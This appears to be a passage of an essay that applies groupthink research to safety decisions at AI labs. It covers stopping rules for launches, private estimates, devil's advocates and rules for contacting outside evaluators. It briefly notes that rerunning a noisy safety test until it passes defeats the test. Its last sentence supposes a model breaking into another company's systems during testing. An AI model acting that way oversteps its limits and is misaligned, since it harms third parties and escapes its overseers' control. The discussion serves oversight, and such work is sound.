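In 1977 Flowers gave groups of students a school personnel crisis to resolve and briefly trained their leaders in one of two styles. Directive leaders proposed a solution at the start and stressed that the team had to agree. Open leaders waited until everyone else had made a suggestion and stressed that the group should discuss every viewpoint. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reports 160 participants in 40 groups, which met for about half an hour. According to a popular account in The Good Men Project, groups with open leaders shared almost twice as many facts and made 25 per cent more proposals. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference.

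Leana found much the same in 1985, when 208 students in 52 groups spent about 20 minutes on a hypothetical business problem. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the one their leader had announced. But Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, notes that members of these groups expressed less agreement with the leader's solution in private. In Kelman's terms, some had probably complied without being convinced.

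These results are less surprising than they look. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, point out that a leader who promotes one answer and cuts off discussion almost by definition leaves the group with fewer options. More options also don't necessarily lead to a better decision. However, in a 1986 study of business students, Moorhead and Montanari found that groups whose leaders pushed a solution discussed more alternatives, although they also discouraged dissent more.

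Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. Kyle (1980), in *Groupthink in decision making*, put 192 government and corporate employees into groups of four to discuss immigration and capital punishment. The leader's style affected the quality of the discussion more than stress or the group's closeness did. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, studied real decisions in Cold War crises and found that faulty ones tended to come from groups without a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure. Their findings are correlations, but they concern powerful people making decisions that mattered.

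At a lab, having the leader speak last might have less effect than it did in Flowers's study. Her leaders had not previously announced launch dates, whereas everyone in the engineer's meeting knows what the chief executive wants, even if he says nothing. Someone who hasn't promised the date to anyone would make a better chair.

### Openness that staff can see

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied whether employees of a restaurant chain spoke up more to managers who were open to their ideas. They surveyed 3,149 crew members, such as cooks and servers, in one study and followed 223 shift managers over ten months in another. Openness was related to speaking up in both studies. Inspirational leadership, which involves motivating people with a vision, was related to speaking up in the first study, but not in the second once the researchers accounted for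 earlier speaking up.

The effects of leadership were modest. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* reports that leadership explained an additional 6 per cent of the differences in how much people spoke up in the first study and 2 per cent in the second. The first study also relied entirely on what employees said about themselves and their managers, so a contented employee might have rated both themselves and their manager favourably.

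Detert and Burris distinguish managers who claim to be open from managers whose behaviour shows it. An open-door policy is only a claim, so an engineer learns more from seeing her manager ask a colleague what worries him, listen to the answer and change a plan because of it. This matters at AI labs, where leaders often inspire people with a vision but may not show them that they can safely question it.

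Restaurant workers can easily find a similar job nearby, and Detert and Burris suggest that a manager's openness may matter more to people who can't easily change jobs. That describes an engineer on a work visa better than a famous researcher with other job offers. The link between openness and speaking up was also stronger for shift managers with better performance ratings, so an open manager may do least for people who already feel insecure.

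MacMillan et al. found that employees on good terms with their leader were less likely to send information about threats, so a manager shouldn't rely on his friends to warn him. In the launch meeting, he could ask each person, including his friends, for the strongest reason to delay the launch.

### Groups that expect criticism

The engineer has information that most of her colleagues lack. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) studied this kind of problem in *Quality of decision making and group norms*. They adapted an exercise in which some facts are known to every group member and others to only one. A group that discusses only what everyone knows tends to choose badly. Some groups had a norm of thinking critically, and others of maintaining consensus.

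In both of their studies, only the critical norm improved decisions. Groups that aimed for consensus placed more value on information everyone already shared, which seemed to explain the difference. In the second study, the norms didn't affect decisions people made alone. If this carries over, changing what the engineer's colleagues expect of each other in the meeting may help her more than sending them on a course in critical thinking.

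The exercise fits the engineer's case unusually well, but the researchers designed a problem that the group could solve by pooling its facts. Her colleagues may share everything they know and still not understand the scores. They would then have to decide how much risk to accept, which takes more than a habit of criticism.

### Why a devil's advocate isn't enough

Janis recommended having at least one devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group, at every meeting. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018) includes Nemeth's account of one experiment, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. She saw arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other participants. Two of these supposed participants agreed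 with her that the award should be low. A third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments, so any difference in their effects had to come from what participants thought of the person arguing. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held, and didn't prompt the wider thinking that sincere dissent can produce.

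*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether participants were merely confused about what the devil's advocate really believed. The researchers varied whether people knew his real opinion and whether it matched the side he was arguing, and they counted and rated the solutions that people came up with. The sincere dissenter still did better than the devil's advocate.

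Acting as devil's advocate is probably safer than dissenting, because nobody can call a colleague disloyal for doing what the chair asked. But colleagues can also ignore a devil's advocate more easily, and the lab may mistake the performance for a sincere case for waiting. The chair could instead ask an engineer who disagrees to present her own objection, then formally thank her for it. This would give her some of the protection of an assigned role without making her pretend.

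If nobody disagrees, the people who favour the launch can write the case against it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes investors who choose a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and then have to answer questions about them. She considers this close to real dissent because it makes people think seriously about the drawbacks. The idea is promising, but she observed it in practice and did not test it in an experiment. The engineer's manager might understand her scores much better after spending three days trying to prove that they were dangerous.

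### Changing the engineer's meeting

A lab could apply these findings to its next launch in four steps:

1. **Agree on the conditions for stopping.** Months beforehand, the team writes down what would delay the release. For instance, if a safety score moves by more than ten points and nobody can explain it within three days, the date moves back by two weeks.
2. **Describe the mission so that an objection can serve it.** The launch plan could include the sentence "A release we can't explain fails the mission, even if it is on time."
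3. **Write estimates before talking.** Each person privately writes down how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and why. The chair shows everybody the answers before discussion starts.
4. **Let the leader speak last.** The person who owns the date gives an opinion only after the others have finished.

With the stopping rule in place, the engineer can report that a condition applies instead of asking for a favour, and anyone who still wants to launch has to argue for an exception. Nobody seems to have tested such rules on launch decisions, but Esser reports that three of four laboratory studies gave some support to the idea that methodical procedures protect groups from groupthink.

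Every run of a test has to count under the rule. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test by luck. If the team can run the test five times and keep the best result, the chance of passing at least once is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The team also needs to decide who can grant an exception. Esser cites an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that needed unanimity made poorer decisions than groups that decided by majority. A unanimity rule would also make the engineer the only person blocking the decision. If a named executive decides after hearing her, and the minutes record her reasons, she can disagree without having to prevail over her colleagues.

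The case for written estimates is that early opinions are hard to dislodge. *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* reports that groups adopt the first solution to gain enough support about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its quality. The same review cites work by Maier and Solem in which minority opinions had little influence in groups without a leader. A show of hands would make early opinions even harder to dislodge. According to a BCcampus textbook, President Kennedy sometimes asked his Bay of Pigs advisers to state their opinions aloud before they had discussed an idea's merits.

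Privacy alone may not be enough to prevent conformity. Bond and Smith found that Americans conformed about as much when the majority would never see their answers as when it would. The engineer's colleagues therefore need to write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's, including in the corridor.

Changing the wording of the mission has the least direct evidence behind it. Packer's experiments suggest that committed members will object when they see a practice as harmful to the group, so it may help to state in the mission, in advance, that an unexplained result harms the group. A manager could still repeat that statement and launch anyway, but an engineer who objects could cite it.

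### Contact with evaluators, and terms for leaving

An engineer who wants to ask an outside evaluator about her scores needs to know beforehand what she may send. Her lab could give safety staff a page of written rules covering which results they can share freely, which need permission and from whom, which messaging apps they may use, and whether they have to keep the messages.

Managers should answer requests for permission in writing and by a deadline. Otherwise a manager can block a conversation by never replying, or approve it and leave the engineer with no proof. A signed note of what Balesni could discuss with Greenblatt would have left Balesni and OpenAI with less to argue about.

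OpenAI has said it agrees with the dismissed researchers' call for such rules. The rules needn't allow everything to be shared, as Anthropic's limit on sharing model designs with METR shows. No list will cover every case, and a lab that wants to punish someone could search a long one for a minor breach. A short list with a named person to ask would be harder to misuse.

Exit terms also affect employees who have no plans to leave. If former colleagues can speak freely, an engineer can find out from them how the lab treated earlier objections. She may also speak more frankly if she knows she could resign and keep both the shares she has earned and her right to criticise. The terms should protect trade secrets but let her criticise the company and say that the agreement exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in 2024 to drop their bans on criticism.

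A promise in an employment contract protects a dissenting employee better than one in a company policy, because the company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Anonymous channels, confidants outside the management chain and internal forums can also help, especially for staff who can't afford to lose their jobs.

### Speed and cohesion

Encouraging open disagreement takes time, and a team that keeps arguing may stop working well together. A lab that believes a careless rival is close behind will take these objections seriously. Some evidence supports the concern about time. Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, found that groups whose leaders pushed their own solution decided faster than other groups, though they discussed fewer facts. Richardson (1994) also found that groups with nondirective leaders took longer.

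Aldag and Fuller add that groupthink research has mostly ignored what a group might reasonably want besides a good decision, such as members who will carry it out. A launch team that reaches a slightly worse decision and works hard on it may do better than one that keeps reopening a good decision. But quick agreement doesn't guarantee commitment. The directive leaders in Leana's study got their groups to accept a solution that members supported less in private, and those members might not have worked hard for it.

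Disagreement may also do less damage to a group that is close because of its work. Mullen and colleagues reviewed nine laboratory studies and, according to Esser, found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality. Their data suggested that cohesion might harm decisions in large groups when it came from members liking each other, rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group. If that is right, a lab can encourage people to care about the work without encouraging them to protect each other's feelings. But the two are hard to separate among people who have worked late together for years. Rose also cites a survey of 28 teams from seven firms in which high trust was associated with a greater risk of groupthink.

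None of the four steps requires constant argument. Writing estimates takes ten minutes, and the stopping rule settles some disputes before anyone is tired or angry. After the decision, the team can get on with the launch unless somebody brings new information. A leader can also be firm about when discussion starts and ends. *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making Can Be Both Virtue and Vice* (Peterson, 1997) uses studies of elite and experimental groups to challenge the view that directive leaders are simply bad for decisions.

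The main drawback is that the lab loses two weeks when an objection succeeds. If the scores turn out to mean nothing, the delay will have been a false alarm, but a rule that never produced one would probably be too weak. The team can limit unnecessary delays by choosing its thresholds carefully and checking afterwards how many delays uncovered a real fault. Some decisions can't wait for a discussion. If the lab's model starts breaking into another company's systems during a test, the engineer should be able to stop it at once and explain later.
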